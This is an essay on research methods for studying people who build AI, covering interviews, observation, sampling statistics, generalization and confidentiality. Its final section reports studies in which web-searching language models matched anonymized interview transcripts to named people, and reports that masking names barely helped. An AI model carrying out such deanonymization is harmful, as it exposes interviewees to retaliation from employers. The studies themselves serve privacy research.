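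Interviews also make planned comparisons easier. For one book, Michèle Lamont interviewed French and American men matched by education and occupation. An ethnographer usually has to study whichever site she can get into, and can't easily tell which of its features are unique to it.

Lamont and Swidler concede that observation is better for studying how people interact in natural settings. They also warn that interviews encourage people to tell coherent stories, so in hindsight a life seems to have had a direction that it lacked at the time. This is a problem for accounts of AI work. Someone who resigned in protest may remember each earlier disagreement as a step toward leaving, even if she still expected to stay after most of them.

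The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews can reveal feelings and expectations, and can help to reconstruct events that nobody can observe any more. They have the stronger case on claims about conduct, such as "engineers ignore fairness reports" or "reviews rarely change a release". Lamont and Swidler have the stronger case on claims about what fairness means to an engineer, or how she justifies shipping a product she has doubts about. *Interviews and Inference* (Tavory 2020) notes another argument from the interviewers' side, that talk is itself a kind of action. This is certainly true of ethics staff, whose job consists largely of persuading colleagues, but an interviewer hears only their account of those conversations.

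### A director who noticed no problems

The director whom Ali and colleagues call Siva said he had never noticed an ethical problem around a launch, and that such issues rarely surfaced at his well-managed company. His answer is good evidence of what he was willing to tell a researcher, but it could mean at least five different things about the company.

| What the answer could reflect | What would support this reading |
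|---|---|
| Few problems occur, or teams fix them early | Test results and user complaints that show few problems, or fixes dated well before launch |
| Staff settle or drop problems before he hears of them | Reports that people below him closed, with no copy sent to him |
| He hears of problems but regards them as matters of quality or law | Launch papers he received that list biased results under "accuracy" or "compliance" |
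| He knows of ethical problems and is protecting his employer | Messages in which he discussed one |
| He is describing how a well-managed company should work | A different answer when an interviewer takes him through his last three launches one by one |

Academics have criticized racial bias in his part of the company, which makes the first explanation less likely but doesn't help much in choosing among the others. The others also call for different remedies. If reports never reach the director, the company needs a better way of passing them on, but that wouldn't help if he reads them and calls them something else.

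An interviewer without access to the company's files can still narrow the possible explanations. In her research, Ann Swidler asked for examples whenever people generalized, and sometimes challenged their reasoning harder than interviewers are usually advised to. A director who can't recall what delayed any of his recent launches may know little about them.

### Studies that watched AI work

A few researchers have watched people build AI systems. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with a technology organization that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI procedures. Between April and November 2023, they sat in on three meetings of the governance team, eight project meetings, and four working sessions between a member of the governance team and a data scientist. They also interviewed five people and talked informally with two developers.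 They weren't allowed to record, so they relied on about 50 pages of notes from about 22 hours of observation.

The governance team had written templates and training modules and patiently coached staff. Yet responsible AI came up only once in the project meetings, and only in passing. In one working session, a data scientist filled in the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the section on fairness. In interviews, the governance team could have described its efforts truthfully and at length, but interviews would probably have missed how rarely the subject came up in meetings, because people remember arguments much better than they remember subjects nobody raised.

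After several project meetings, the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, who immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". This sounds a lot like Siva, but here the researchers had attended the meetings and knew how little anyone had discussed the matter. They suspect, though they say this is a guess, that practitioners have learned from news stories to associate responsible AI with race and gender, and so overlook risks such as privacy violations. They also don't identify a harm that the team had missed, so the data scientist may have happened to be right.

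Samir Passi spent six months doing fieldwork with a data science team at an American technology company. In "Problem Formulation and Fairness" (2019), he and Solon Barocas describe a project to find better sales leads for car dealers among people with poor credit. The staff had to define "better" as something measurable that a model could predict, and credit scores became central to their definition. Such choices affect who gets an offer, but the team rarely made them with ethics explicitly in mind. An interviewer who asked about fairness might have heard only about the finished model. In "Trust in Data Science" (2018), Passi and Steven Jackson show that the team's trust in its results depended on the numbers and also on negotiation between colleagues, which a reported accuracy figure leaves out.

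*Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (Wu, 2024, *AI and Ethics*) is a study of the Belgrade AI lab of a Swiss-Maltese nonprofit that trains diplomats. From October to December 2023, Wu visited twice, joined online meetings, interviewed staff and examined code. Following Florian Jaton, who adapted the older laboratory studies to AI, he recorded how people assembled a system step by step, without deciding beforehand which values to look for.

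The lab was building a system to summarize international conferences and answer questions about them. Its manager often worried about sentences such as "Donald Trump says that there should be a wall". This was the official American position only if Trump was president when he said it, and the system couldn't tell whether he was, so it might mislead a diplomat. The manager always described this as a performance problem. If an interviewer had asked him about ethical problems, he might well have said there weren't any.

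Wu then argues that every technical design decision is also an ethical one. This claim is too broad to be useful, because a researcher who accepts it can no longer distinguish a lab that worries about misleading people from one that only wants a faster program. His example supports the more modest conclusion that interviewers should ask what worried people about a system, and researchers should decide during analysis which worries were ethical.

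### What observers miss or change

People may behave differently when someone is taking notes. Jerolmack and Khan cite Sudhir Venkatesh, who found that residents of a public housing project were insincere in much of what they first said and did in front of him. Over time they let him watch tense negotiations with one another and the police, where they couldn't easily perform for him. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is probably the last week before a launch, but managers have good reason to keep visitors out then.

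The staff whom Nahar and colleagues watched had reason to think that their visitors cared about responsible AI, so politeness should have led them to mention it more while being watched. They hardly mentioned it, which makes the finding more convincing. If they had talked about fairness in every meeting, the finding would have been much harder to interpret, because they might have been doing so out of politeness.

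An observer who takes part in the work can also change it. Wu, a paid intern at the nonprofit, drew flowcharts of how panel discussions usually go and wrote a script that told the system how to summarize them, so some of the assumptions he found in the system were his own. He acknowledges this, and he would have seen less without the job. He describes a "skill-to-access" ratio, meaning that the more programming a researcher can do, the more the lab lets them see, so a sociologist who can't code may be allowed to observe only meetings.

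This is a serious limitation because so much AI work happens on screens. Someone sitting beside an engineer for an afternoon may miss the private message in which her manager tells her not to hold up the release. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that they saw little of everyday development or informal conversation, where people may discuss these issues differently. Szymanski and colleagues avoided part of the problem by reading their team's Slack messages and email, but that team had only three people. At a large company, staff can move a delicate conversation to a channel the researcher hasn't joined.

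All of these studies also describe a single organization or team, and none was at a frontier lab.

### Checking accounts against documents

Documents can fill some of these gaps, as they did for Vaughan at NASA. If an interviewee says a safety test delayed a launch, a calendar with the original date would help confirm it. Issue trackers, where teams log faults and requests, show who reported a problem, who closed it and when. Successive drafts of a test report can show that a warning became milder, and messages may show who asked for the change. Researchers can check managers' claims that they reward caution against written performance goals.

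Some of this material is public. Wu mentions that Meta published the log its staff kept while training a language model called OPT. Such logs are good for tracking what changed and when. They are less likely to include the other options people considered, so Wu proposes that an ethnographer inside the lab keep a second log of those options and the reasons for decisions.

Documents can mislead too. One team that Nahar and colleagues studied filled in its responsible AI templates after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied. An auditor who saw only the completed forms might take them as proof that the team had considered the risks. The forms' edit history would show that the answers came after the decisions they were supposed to guide.

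An ethnographer's field notes are also an account that readers usually have to take on trust. *Interrogating Ethnography*, a 2017 book, criticized common practices in ethnography and suggested how to make them more rigorous. Social Science Space's *Parsing Fact and Perception in Ethnography* (2021), by the same author, welcomes a reply that Jerolmack co-wrote for a leading sociology journal. Company secrecy makes field notes harder to check, since a researcher may be unable to share them or even name the site. She can at least say which events she saw herself, which she heard about, and which she confirmed in a document.

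### When to call a study ethnographic

Lamont and Swidler complain that people now use "ethnography" for any kind of observation. They describe a classic ethnographer as someone who lived with a group for a long time, systematically mapped its institutions and beliefs, watched how people used them in practice, and kept asking about whatever she didn't understand. Few studies of AI practitioners would meet this standard.

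van Voorst and Ahlin, two anthropologists who study AI, set less demanding conditions in a 2024 commentary. They ask for committed fieldwork, even if it is short, for trust between the researcher and the participants, and for attention to things that are subtle, ambiguous or conspicuously missing. These conditions are better suited to an industry where six months of access is a rare achievement. They still exclude a set of one-hour video calls, however good the questions were.

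By this standard, Passi's six months easily qualify, and Wu's three months in a lab where he also worked probably do too. Nahar and colleagues call their approach "ethnographically informed". That seems right for 22 hours of observation over eight months, even though their main finding came from noticing what was missing. Ali and colleagues observed for longer, but at public events, where nobody was deciding whether to release a product.

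## What a small sample can show about a whole company

A researcher may watch one team closely or interview 25 people, but most readers want to know about the company those people work for. How well the evidence supports a claim about the whole company depends on what the claim is.

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab tells an interviewer that her manager cut a warning from a safety report the week before a launch. The interviewer might conclude that managers at this lab sometimes cut warnings. He might go further and conclude that one engineer in five has had a warning cut, that managers do it because they answer for launch dates but not for later harm, or that cutting warnings is characteristic of this lab. These four conclusions are about whether the practice occurs, how common it is, what causes it, and whether it characterizes the lab.

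Each conclusion needs different evidence. One well-supported case shows that something occurs, and here the two versions of the report would be enough. To say how common it is, the interviewer needs a list of everyone who writes such reports, then answers from a random sample of them or from nearly all of them. To explain it, he has to compare launches where a manager cut a warning with launches where a manager left one in. To call it characteristic of the lab, he needs to hear from people in several parts of the company and know what happens at other companies.

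### What follows from random sampling

In a random sample, everyone on a list has a known chance of selection. If 10% of a lab's staff have had a warning cut, each randomly chosen interviewee has a 90% chance of not having had one cut. The chance that none of 25 interviewees has had a warning cut is 0.9^25, or about 7%, so the chance that at least one of them has is about 93%. With seven interviewees, that chance is only 52%. The table gives the same calculation for other shares. Seven is the number of Field and colleagues' participants who worked at frontier labs at the time, 25 is their whole sample, and 53 is the number of staff that Anthropic's own team interviewed.

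| Share of staff with the experience | 7 interviews | 25 interviews | 53 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 22% | 41% |
| 5% | 30% | 72% | 93% |
| 10% | 52% | 93% | over 99% |
| 25% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |

These figures assume that everyone who has had the experience will mention it. If only half of them do, an experience that 10% of staff share is as hard to find as one that 5% share, and it probably won't come up in seven interviews.

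A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how common something is. If 20 of 25 randomly chosen employees hold a view, the best estimate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 59% to 93%. (Intervals calculated this way from many random samples would contain the true share at least 95% of the time.) This result supports saying that most employees hold the view, but not that four out of five do.

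*How many cases do I need?* (Small, 2009) gives a formula for the number of people a researcher would need for a more precise answer: n = z²p(1 − p)/c², where c is the acceptable error, p is the expected share, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With an error of five percentage points and the most cautious assumption, that p is 50%, n is 385. At a lab with only 1,000 engineers, 278 interviews would be enough, but that is still more than a quarter of the engineers, so Small recommends a survey for such questions.

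### People who were not interviewed

None of the interview studies in this field used a random sample in which everyone invited took part. Twenty of Field and colleagues' 25 participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but nobody knows what the other 157 people they invited think. The number of people who hold this view among all 182 invited could be anywhere from 20 (11%), if none of the other 157 share it, to 177 (97%), if all of them do.

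Neither extreme is likely. If the 157 people who did not take part were half as likely to hold the view as those who did, about 45% of everyone invited would hold it, compared with a large majority of participants. That assumption is mild, because people who worry about a subject are more inclined to spend an hour discussing it.

More interviews wouldn't solve this problem. If the team had invited 1,820 people, interviewed 250 and found 200 who held the view, the interval from random sampling would shrink to roughly 75% to 85%. But all or none of the 1,570 people it didn't interview might hold the view, so the share among everyone invited could still be anywhere from 11% to 97%. That range covers only the people invited, many of whom the team had picked for their interest in the subject.

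Survey researchers have the same difficulty. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that asked practitioners to rank the aims of responsible AI. All four ranked privacy first, but two placed fairness and transparency among the higher priorities and two placed them below reliability and safety. The reviewers attribute the disagreement to differences in setting and sampling. A random sample of 201 people, the average size for surveys in their review, would have a margin of error of about seven points, but that margin doesn't include the error from surveying people who don't represent the whole group.

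### What referrals do to the numbers

Referrals weaken the numbers further because friends and teammates tend to have had similar experiences, so their answers partly repeat each other. In an extreme case, five people each refer four teammates whose experiences are identical to their own. The researcher has 25 transcripts but only five independent accounts, and the chance of hearing about an experience that 10% of staff share falls from 93% to 41%.

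Friends in real groups are less alike than this. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent interviews by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar the answers within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For groups of five and a ρ of 0.3, 25 interviews are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. If nine of 11 people held a view, the interval would run from about 48% to 98%, and the researcher could no longer be confident that a majority held it.

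Field and colleagues asked for names of people who might disagree, which may have made the answers in their study less alike. But their published list of participants doesn't show who referred whom, so readers can't calculate ρ.

Small argues that referrals are no worse than cold calls. He imagines a student, Jane, who calls 100 people at random and gets 35 interviews. He guesses that she might have got 75 with personal introductions. Her 35 are not a random sample either, because only people polite and outgoing enough to talk to a stranger for two hours agreed. He is right that she can't call the 35 representative. But the 75 would come from a few circles of acquaintances, so she would know more about a narrower group.

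### Generalizing from cases instead of samples

Small advises Jane to stop thinking of her interviewees as a sample. He wrote for sociologists of poverty and immigration, whose work statisticians often review. Some of these sociologists had responded by looking for a "typical" neighborhood to study, which he thinks is hopeless. A researcher could interview a woman with the median American's age, schooling and income for 200 hours without learning what Americans think about Turkey joining the European Union. By the same reasoning, a year inside a "typical" AI lab wouldn't show what the other labs are like.

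The alternative is analytic generalization, in which a researcher generalizes from a case to a theory about how something happens. Small follows the anthropologist Clyde Mitchell, who separated statistical inference from logical inference. An observer who sees one lab ignore a test result has no logical reason to think that labs in general ignore such results. But suppose she follows several results through the lab and finds that who holds which duties affects what happens to them. Managers act on the results when one person is responsible for both the launch date and later complaints, and shelve them when two people split those duties. She then has a reason to expect the same pattern wherever companies divide the work this way, and other researchers can look for it there.

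Small adapts Robert Yin's case-study logic to interviews. The researcher treats each interview as a case, forms an explanation, and chooses the next person to test it. In the lab example, she would look for another team with divided duties to see whether the same thing happens. Then she would look for a team where one person has both duties to see whether the outcome changes as predicted. Small used a version of this method to study how mothers at New York daycare centers became friends. After a few dozen interviews with mothers, and a few fathers, of different incomes and ethnic groups, he had found six or seven routes to friendship, such as fundraisers and mandatory meetings, and later interviews added none.

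This is probably the best approach for research on AI companies, but it has weaknesses. Small goes too far in saying that readers can have as much confidence in such findings as in a series of psychology experiments. An experimenter creates the supposed cause, while an interviewer only hears about it afterwards. The method also requires a researcher to choose the next interviewee, which is hard when about six in seven people say no. And it doesn't show how common the pattern is, so a theory about divided duties could be correct but apply to only one lab.

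#### The extended case method

The extended case method explains what happens at one site by the outside forces acting on it. As Wadham (2012) describes it in *The Extended Case Method in Practice*, the researcher starts with an existing theory, looks for what it fails to explain in the case, and rebuilds the theory.

The sociologist Michael Burawoy, in *The Extended Case Method* (1998), illustrates the method with his research in Zambia, where he took a job in the copper industry's personnel research unit four years after independence. Government figures showed Zambians moving into jobs that white expatriates had held. Burawoy found that when a Zambian became a mine captain, the white captain often moved up to a newly created post and took many of his powers with him. To explain why nobody stopped this, Burawoy looked outside the mine. The government got more than half its revenue from copper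 and was afraid to disturb the industry, and the miners' unions cared more about wages than about who became a supervisor. A researcher who found a head of AI ethics with an impressive title and no say over products could likewise ask what investors, customers and regulators want from the post.

Burawoy does not worry whether the mine he studied was typical, because he wanted to improve a theory. Small's objection is that readers can't tell what the case reveals about other cases unless they already accept the researcher's picture of society. Burawoy started from Marxist class analysis, and he later thought he had underestimated international forces such as the world price of copper. A researcher who expects investors to explain everything at an AI lab could similarly underestimate other forces.

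### When to stop interviewing

Many researchers justify their sample size by saying they reached saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new themes. According to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 for building theories. They meant that new data had stopped adding to a category in the theory. Later researchers used the term more loosely to mean that new data had stopped adding any new information.

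Some researchers have tried to specify how many interviews are enough. *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Breakfast Clubs*, a study of English schools, cites a finding by Guest and colleagues that 12 participants were enough, and a rule from Francis and colleagues to analyze ten interviews and then continue until three in a row add nothing new. But even with random sampling, 13 interviews, the minimum under that rule, would have about a 25% chance of missing an experience that 10% of staff share. *Practical guidance to qualitative research. Part 3* notes that researchers often do two or three more interviews to confirm that they have finished. Three more interviews would have a 73% chance of missing the same experience.

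Saturation also depends on who is in the sample. A group of friends from one research team will probably repeat one another quickly, so an interviewer could reach saturation without interviewing a lawyer or a product manager. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* concludes that there is no definitive guidance on how to define or measure saturation, and that loosely structured interviews may need more participants. There is also no fixed set of themes to exhaust if Braun and Clarke are right that researchers construct themes instead of finding them.

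Kirsti Malterud and colleagues proposed "information power" as another guide to sample size. The more relevant information each participant provides, the fewer participants a study needs. A small sample can be enough if the question is narrow, the participants know the subject well, the conversations are good, and the researcher works from a theory and analyzes a few cases in depth. Janice Morse had made a similar point, according to *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*. Information power suits research on AI labs, where a few people who attended a release meeting may know more about it than hundreds of their colleagues.

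The objection is that researchers judge the information power of their own samples, and no test shows when they are wrong. Well-informed people may also have the most to hide. The three people at the meeting could describe it in detail and still all leave out the same argument.

Sampling for range, which Small discusses, may be a partial remedy. The researcher decides in advance to interview a certain number of people from each relevant group, even if she can't choose them randomly. At a lab, she might interview four people each from the research, security, legal and product teams. She still couldn't say what share of all staff held a given view, but she would be less likely to mistake the research team's view for the company's.

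### Many companies in one sample

Most studies of AI practitioners combine people from several employers and conceal who works where. Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 people at 13 companies, so at least ten of the companies had only one participant. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organizations, at least 12 of which had only one participant. When a company has a single participant, readers can't tell whether an answer reflects the company or that person's job, manager or mood.

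A sample that combines several companies can also produce a description that fits none of them. For example, three of ten companies might review products too late and give reviewers no veto, another three might review products too late and keep reorganizing their ethics teams, and the other four might give reviewers no veto and keep reorganizing those teams. Late reviews would then occur at six companies, missing vetoes at seven and constant reorganization at seven. A paper could truthfully report each as a problem at most of the companies, and a reader would naturally picture a company with all three problems, although none of the ten has more than two.

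Field and colleagues group xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic under the label "Frontier AI Company". In their abstract, they name all of these except xAI among the places participants came from. Eleven participants had worked at a frontier lab, so each of the four named labs could have supplied anywhere from one to eight of them. Yet some participants thought the differences between labs mattered, and three expected companies to differ on whether to release research-capable AI or keep it internal.

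Burawoy criticizes research that adds up cases "as though they were independent atoms". He would compare two companies and trace the causes of their differences. Researchers who can't name the companies could still label them A, B and C and say how many people at each reported a problem, as long as this doesn't identify anyone. Small thinks that confidentiality rules encourage sociologists to describe neighborhoods without their history or politics. Without such details, an unnamed "large technology company" can easily seem typical.

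A company may have no single position to discover, even when a study includes several of its people. Burawoy went to Zambia to find the mining companies' policy toward the new government and learned on the job that they had none. Experts like him wrote policies to justify decisions that managers had already made. He suspected that if he had been an outsider, he would have pieced together a policy from the managers' explanations.

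### Judging one claim about Anthropic

Field and colleagues provide the best interview evidence on whether Anthropic's leaders encourage its researchers to discuss the risks of AI systems that improve themselves. All seven of their participants who then worked at frontier labs said their companies encouraged such discussions. If the seven were a random sample of all frontier-lab researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would say the same would run from 59% to 100%. But the sample wasn't random, and the paper doesn't show how many of the seven worked at Anthropic. Possibly none did, because the only participant from Anthropic could have been one of the four who had left their labs.

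The claim is still probably true of some teams at Anthropic. The seven answers agreed, and the company has endorsed a public statement by lab employees about automating AI research, so its leaders aren't avoiding the subject. The evidence doesn't show that most Anthropic researchers have received this encouragement. It also gives no reason to think Anthropic differs from its competitors, since the seven respondents probably came from more than one lab.

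A few more interviews could settle whether leaders raise the subject. Two or three current employees on different teams, recruited separately, could each describe a particular occasion when a leader did. If another employee said her manager had told her to drop the subject, the claim would still hold for some teams but not for the whole company. To explain the difference, the researcher could compare her team with one that talks freely and ask whether the managers differ or whether the second team had hired people who were already worried.

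Documents such as invitations and agendas would show how often leaders raised the subject for discussion, and a written instruction to keep it out of general channels would be strong evidence against the claim. Neither kind of document would show whether a junior researcher felt free to disagree.

Finding out whether most researchers have had this encouragement would require a survey. An outside team could ask every researcher, anonymously, whether anyone senior to them had invited such a discussion in the past three months. Suppose 80% of those who replied said yes. When Anthropic's own team messaged staff directly for its 2025 survey, 31% responded. At that rate, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 94%, depending on how the rest would have answered. The yes answers would make up a majority of all researchers only if the response rate exceeded 62.5%. The team would also need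 to ask researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same question before calling the practice characteristic of Anthropic.

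## Protecting participants from being identified

Readers could judge most claims about an AI company better if they knew who made them and where that person worked, but those details could also get an employee fired. Researchers therefore have to decide what to leave out, and participants have to decide how much to say before they know how well those omissions will protect them.

### Anonymity and confidentiality

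Interviewers often promise anonymity when they mean confidentiality, which is a promise not to tell others who a participant is. Tolich and Tumilty (2020), in *Practicing Ethics and Ethics Praxis*, use the dictionary meaning of "anonymous", which is that nobody knows the source. A questionnaire without names can meet this standard, since the researcher can't find a respondent's answers even to delete them if she changes her mind. An interviewer, however, always knows who said what. Tolich interviewed a supermarket clerk decades ago and still hears her voice whenever he reads her words. He has kept her identity confidential by never revealing her name, but her words can't be anonymous.

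Even if a researcher keeps that promise, readers may work out who a participant is from the traits that a study reports, which is called deductive disclosure. Karen Kaiser discussed the problem in a 2009 article about her interviews with breast cancer survivors. One survivor, Rachel, had signed a consent form that promised precautions to disguise her identity. According to Relias Media's *Avoid 'deductive' disclosures by revamping informed consent*, Kaiser found no way to use Rachel's account without revealing her identity, so she left it out.

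In *Internal Confidentiality*, Tolich (2004) points out that participants in a study may recognize what others told the researcher in private. He calls protection against this "internal confidentiality" and protection against identification by strangers "external confidentiality". Kaiser treats internal confidentiality and deductive disclosure as the same thing, but it is useful to separate them because deductive disclosure is a way of identifying someone that strangers can also use, whereas internal confidentiality concerns what colleagues can recognize. Tolich and Tumilty compare confidentiality to an iceberg because ethics codes address the visible part, identification by strangers, and overlook insiders. Insiders are usually the greater danger to someone at an AI company, since they know more about her and some of them can affect her career.

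### How 40 candidates become one

Suppose a paper quotes a woman from an AI company's safety group who trained as a physicist and recently left. A former colleague reads it and guesses which group it means. Of the group's 40 members, ten were women, three of those women had trained in physics, and one of the three left this spring, so the details together leave one candidate even though none of them is unusual.

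The number of people who fit a description is the size of the group multiplied by the share that each detail leaves, here 40 × 10/40 × 3/10 × 1/3 = 1. In a division of 4,000 people with the same proportions, 100 would fit. A colleague may therefore be able to identify the participant from a description that would protect them from a stranger who doesn't know the company. The manager who handled the physicist's departure might recognize them from the last detail alone.

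A distinctive phrase can identify a participant even when the report mentions none of these traits. If the physicist used to call the final safety review "the car wash" in meetings, everyone who attended them will recognize a quotation that contains it. An account of a known dispute is just as revealing. She might tell the interviewer that she asked for a delay to the voice product and lost the argument in front of the whole team. Changing "the voice product" to "a product" helps only if several people have lost such arguments.

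A reader who recognizes a participant from one quote can also identify that person's other quotes if they carry the same pseudonym or number. *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)*, an interview study of the small research community in Flanders, acknowledges this risk. Ali and colleagues quote an intern, whom they call James, as saying he'd had three bosses in three months. Unless the researchers altered that detail, any of the three bosses might recognize him and then read his other comments on the company.

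A wrong guess can also do harm. Tolich and Tumilty imagine a military survey that reports an answer from a high-ranking woman when there are only three. Readers will speculate about all three, even if only one took part. At the AI company, readers might suspect one of the other two physicists, who never spoke to the researcher and cannot prove it.

### What protection costs the reader

Ali and colleagues' participants worried about being quoted or recognized, especially if they still worked for technology companies. The team did not name the employer of Siva, the director who said that ethical problems rarely surfaced. Readers therefore can't look up the academic criticism of his part of the company, see whether the company answered it, or judge how likely a director was to miss it. The team probably had little choice, since naming the company and his part of it might have let readers narrow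 his identity down to a few directors.

Other teams generalize people's roles. Field and colleagues list all seven participants who then worked at frontier labs as "Research Scientist" at a "Frontier AI Company". The identical entries protect them well, but readers can't tell who trains large models and who studies their risks. Labels also have to be consistent throughout a paper. The same list describes one person only as a doctoral student, but an appendix names the university beside that person's quotations. This undoes the protection unless the participant agreed to it, which they may have, because the team offered to make transcripts public on request.

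Do-Ngoc and Carmel refer to participants by letters, which don't suggest a gender the way a name like "Kate" does. One participant, N, worried that an abuser might be looking over a user's shoulder, which led to a support chatbot with a quick-exit button. Without the letter, readers couldn't connect the concern with the design. But people who build such tools may recognize the chatbot from its features, even if the paper describes N's employer vaguely.

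*Expatriate Nurses' Experiences of Psychological Safety and Cultural Adaptation*, a 2026 study of 17 nurses in Saudi hospitals, takes a stricter approach. It reports traits such as nationality only as totals for the whole sample, never alongside a participant's code. Readers can see the makeup of the sample but can't tell whether a complaint came mainly from one specialty. In a study of an AI lab, the same rule would prevent a comparison between safety staff and product staff, which may be the reason for doing the study. The researcher could compromise by attaching only the trait her argument needs. If she is comparing departments, she could identify each speaker's department but leave out gender and former profession.

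Researchers may need to be more cautious when the news has covered the events they study. *The experiences of dealing with consequences of an avalanche*, a study of soldiers who survived one, limited what it reported about their backgrounds because the media had covered the disaster and the interviews were detailed. A researcher who interviews someone after a widely reported resignation from an AI lab has the same problem, since readers can compare the interview with news reports.

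Participants can help because they know what their colleagues will recognize. Field and colleagues let people review their quotations before publication. In the invented example, the physicist could use such a review to flag "the car wash". But she would see only her own words, and might not learn that another participant had described the same argument and mentioned her training. She might also use the review to soften her criticism. Researchers could offer to paraphrase a risky passage instead of deleting it, and report how many passages participants changed.

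The four people who refused to let Ali and colleagues record them kept more control over what they said, because there was no recording to leak. But without a recording, no one can check the researcher's notes against what they said. People with the most to lose are probably the most likely to refuse, so the evidence on the most sensitive subjects may be the least exact.

Some researchers go further and alter the facts. *The Management of Confidentiality and Anonymity in Social Research* found that researchers protected people by omitting data or changing participants' key characteristics. Omitting a detail is usually better than changing it, because readers know when someone's gender has been left out but may draw a false conclusion if it has been changed.

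### The case against routine masking

In *The Ethical Dilemmas and Social Scientific Trade-offs of Masking in Ethnography*, Jerolmack and Murphy (2019) define masking as hiding or distorting information that identifies people, places and organizations. They question the two reasons ethnographers usually give for it, which are that researchers owe it to participants and that it does no harm to the science because a site's peculiarities don't matter.

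Murphy and Jerolmack's examples of scientific harm come mostly from their published conversation, *Ethnographic Masking in an Era of Data Transparency*. It discusses *Forgive and Remember*, Charles Bosk's study of how a hospital trained its surgeons. Bosk changed the gender of one trainee, and almost 30 years later he revealed that the trainee had been the only woman in the group. He came to think that gender had been central to how the hospital worked. He hadn't noticed this during the study, and changing the trainee's gender kept readers from noticing it.

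Masking also makes it harder to compare one study with another. Jerolmack moved to Williamsport, Pennsylvania, to study how gas drilling was changing the town, and found that another ethnographer had written about the area just before the drilling began. The earlier author had disguised so many leaders, organizations and events that Jerolmack had trouble comparing the two periods. Studies of AI companies will have the same problem. A sociologist who wants to know whether the companies in Ali and colleagues' interviews have changed since 2022 can't go back to them, because only the original team knows which companies they were.

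Masking can also fail to protect people. Nancy Scheper-Hughes called the Irish village in her book *Saints, Scholars, and Schizophrenics* "Ballybran" and scrambled details about the people in it. A reporter publicly identified the village, and the villagers easily worked out who was behind each pseudonym, a failure of internal confidentiality. Scheper-Hughes later wrote that masking "fools few and protects no one", except perhaps the anthropologist.

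Jerolmack would name participants by default and disguise them only as far as ethics requires. He points out that review boards at three universities let him use real names, and that only one participant in his book *The Global Pigeon* asked him not to. Many participants were delighted to find themselves in print. He also thinks it is unethical for researchers to imply a promise of confidentiality they can't be sure of keeping.

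Murphy is less certain. She points out that participants may not want employers or relatives to find the study by searching for their names years later. A pseudonym prevents this even if neighbors can still recognize them. Protection can be worth having even if it fails against some readers, and "Ballybran" shows only that Scheper-Hughes's disguises failed against the villagers and a determined reporter. Jerolmack concedes in the abstract of a talk, *The Ethics of Naming and the Perils of Masking in Ethnography*, that masking is the ethical choice in many cases.

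AI companies are probably among those cases, at least for individual employees. An engineer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may lose her job for appearing in a book, while someone who keeps pigeons risks little. Her permission also covers only herself. If she lets a researcher use her name and then describes how her manager ignored a warning, anyone at the company can identify the manager, who did not consent to being identified.

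Naming the company but not the employee protects participants less when the group studied is small. Jerolmack praises Eric Klinenberg's *Heat Wave*, which gave pseudonyms to the people who died but named Chicago and the two neighborhoods it compared, so that other scholars could test its argument with statistics. In a study of a safety group of 40, however, naming the company would give every reader the short list of possible participants that only colleagues had before. Jerolmack and Murphy's argument therefore applies best to studies that cover a large part of a company, or that describe events old enough that most of the people involved have left. In other cases, researchers could at least keep a private record of the companies' names and agree to release it after a fixed number of years, if the participants consent.

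### Matching transcripts to people with AI

The people who exposed Scheper-Hughes had to take the trouble to look. Language models that can search the web have made such searches much easier. In December 2025, Anthropic released Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses AI to conduct interviews. After removing some identifying details, Anthropic also published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs.

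Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 scientists. A model classified 24 of them as having discussed published work. An AI system with web search matched seven of these to a particular publication, with a very high confidence rating. Li read the transcripts and publications and accepted six of the matches, which is a quarter of the 24 and about 5% of all the scientists. Not every match identified the speaker, because a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. But some of the matches were to theses, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

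Being identified could have harmed the scientists, because some doubted their own technical skills, and others criticized colleagues or described uses of AI that an institution or journal might not allow. The risk of identification may also grow after the interview, since an unpublished project becomes easier to find once its paper appears.

In October 2026, *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the work to all 1,250 transcripts. In a first pass, the model named an individual with high confidence in 61 of them. In another 60, it had only found Anthropic's own dataset on the web. Because results varied between runs, Wen and Li repeated the searches and normally accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. They ended up with 43 "verified" matches, or 3.4% of the transcripts, with a higher rate among scientists than in the other groups.

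"Verified" here means that the answer was consistent, but it could still be wrong. Wen and Li have no list of the participants' real names, or ground truth, to check the answers against. A model could name a scientist's close collaborator four times in a row because the two work on the same project. It could also miss people whom another method would find, so the true number of identifiable participants could be lower or higher than 43. Li's manual check gives more reason to trust the six earlier matches, but it was also done without a list of names. Wen and Li also cite a study by Simon Lermen and colleagues that reported matches for 9 of 33 scientists in the same dataset.

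To measure accuracy against known answers, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best of 15 model setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards.

Removing names did little to stop models from identifying participants. Wen and Li used standard software to mask names and similar details in 143 interviews, choosing only ones in which at least one model setup had already identified the person. After masking, at least one setup still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones, much as Bosk did, worked better and lowered average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors.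 The false details would also mislead any honest researcher who used the transcripts.

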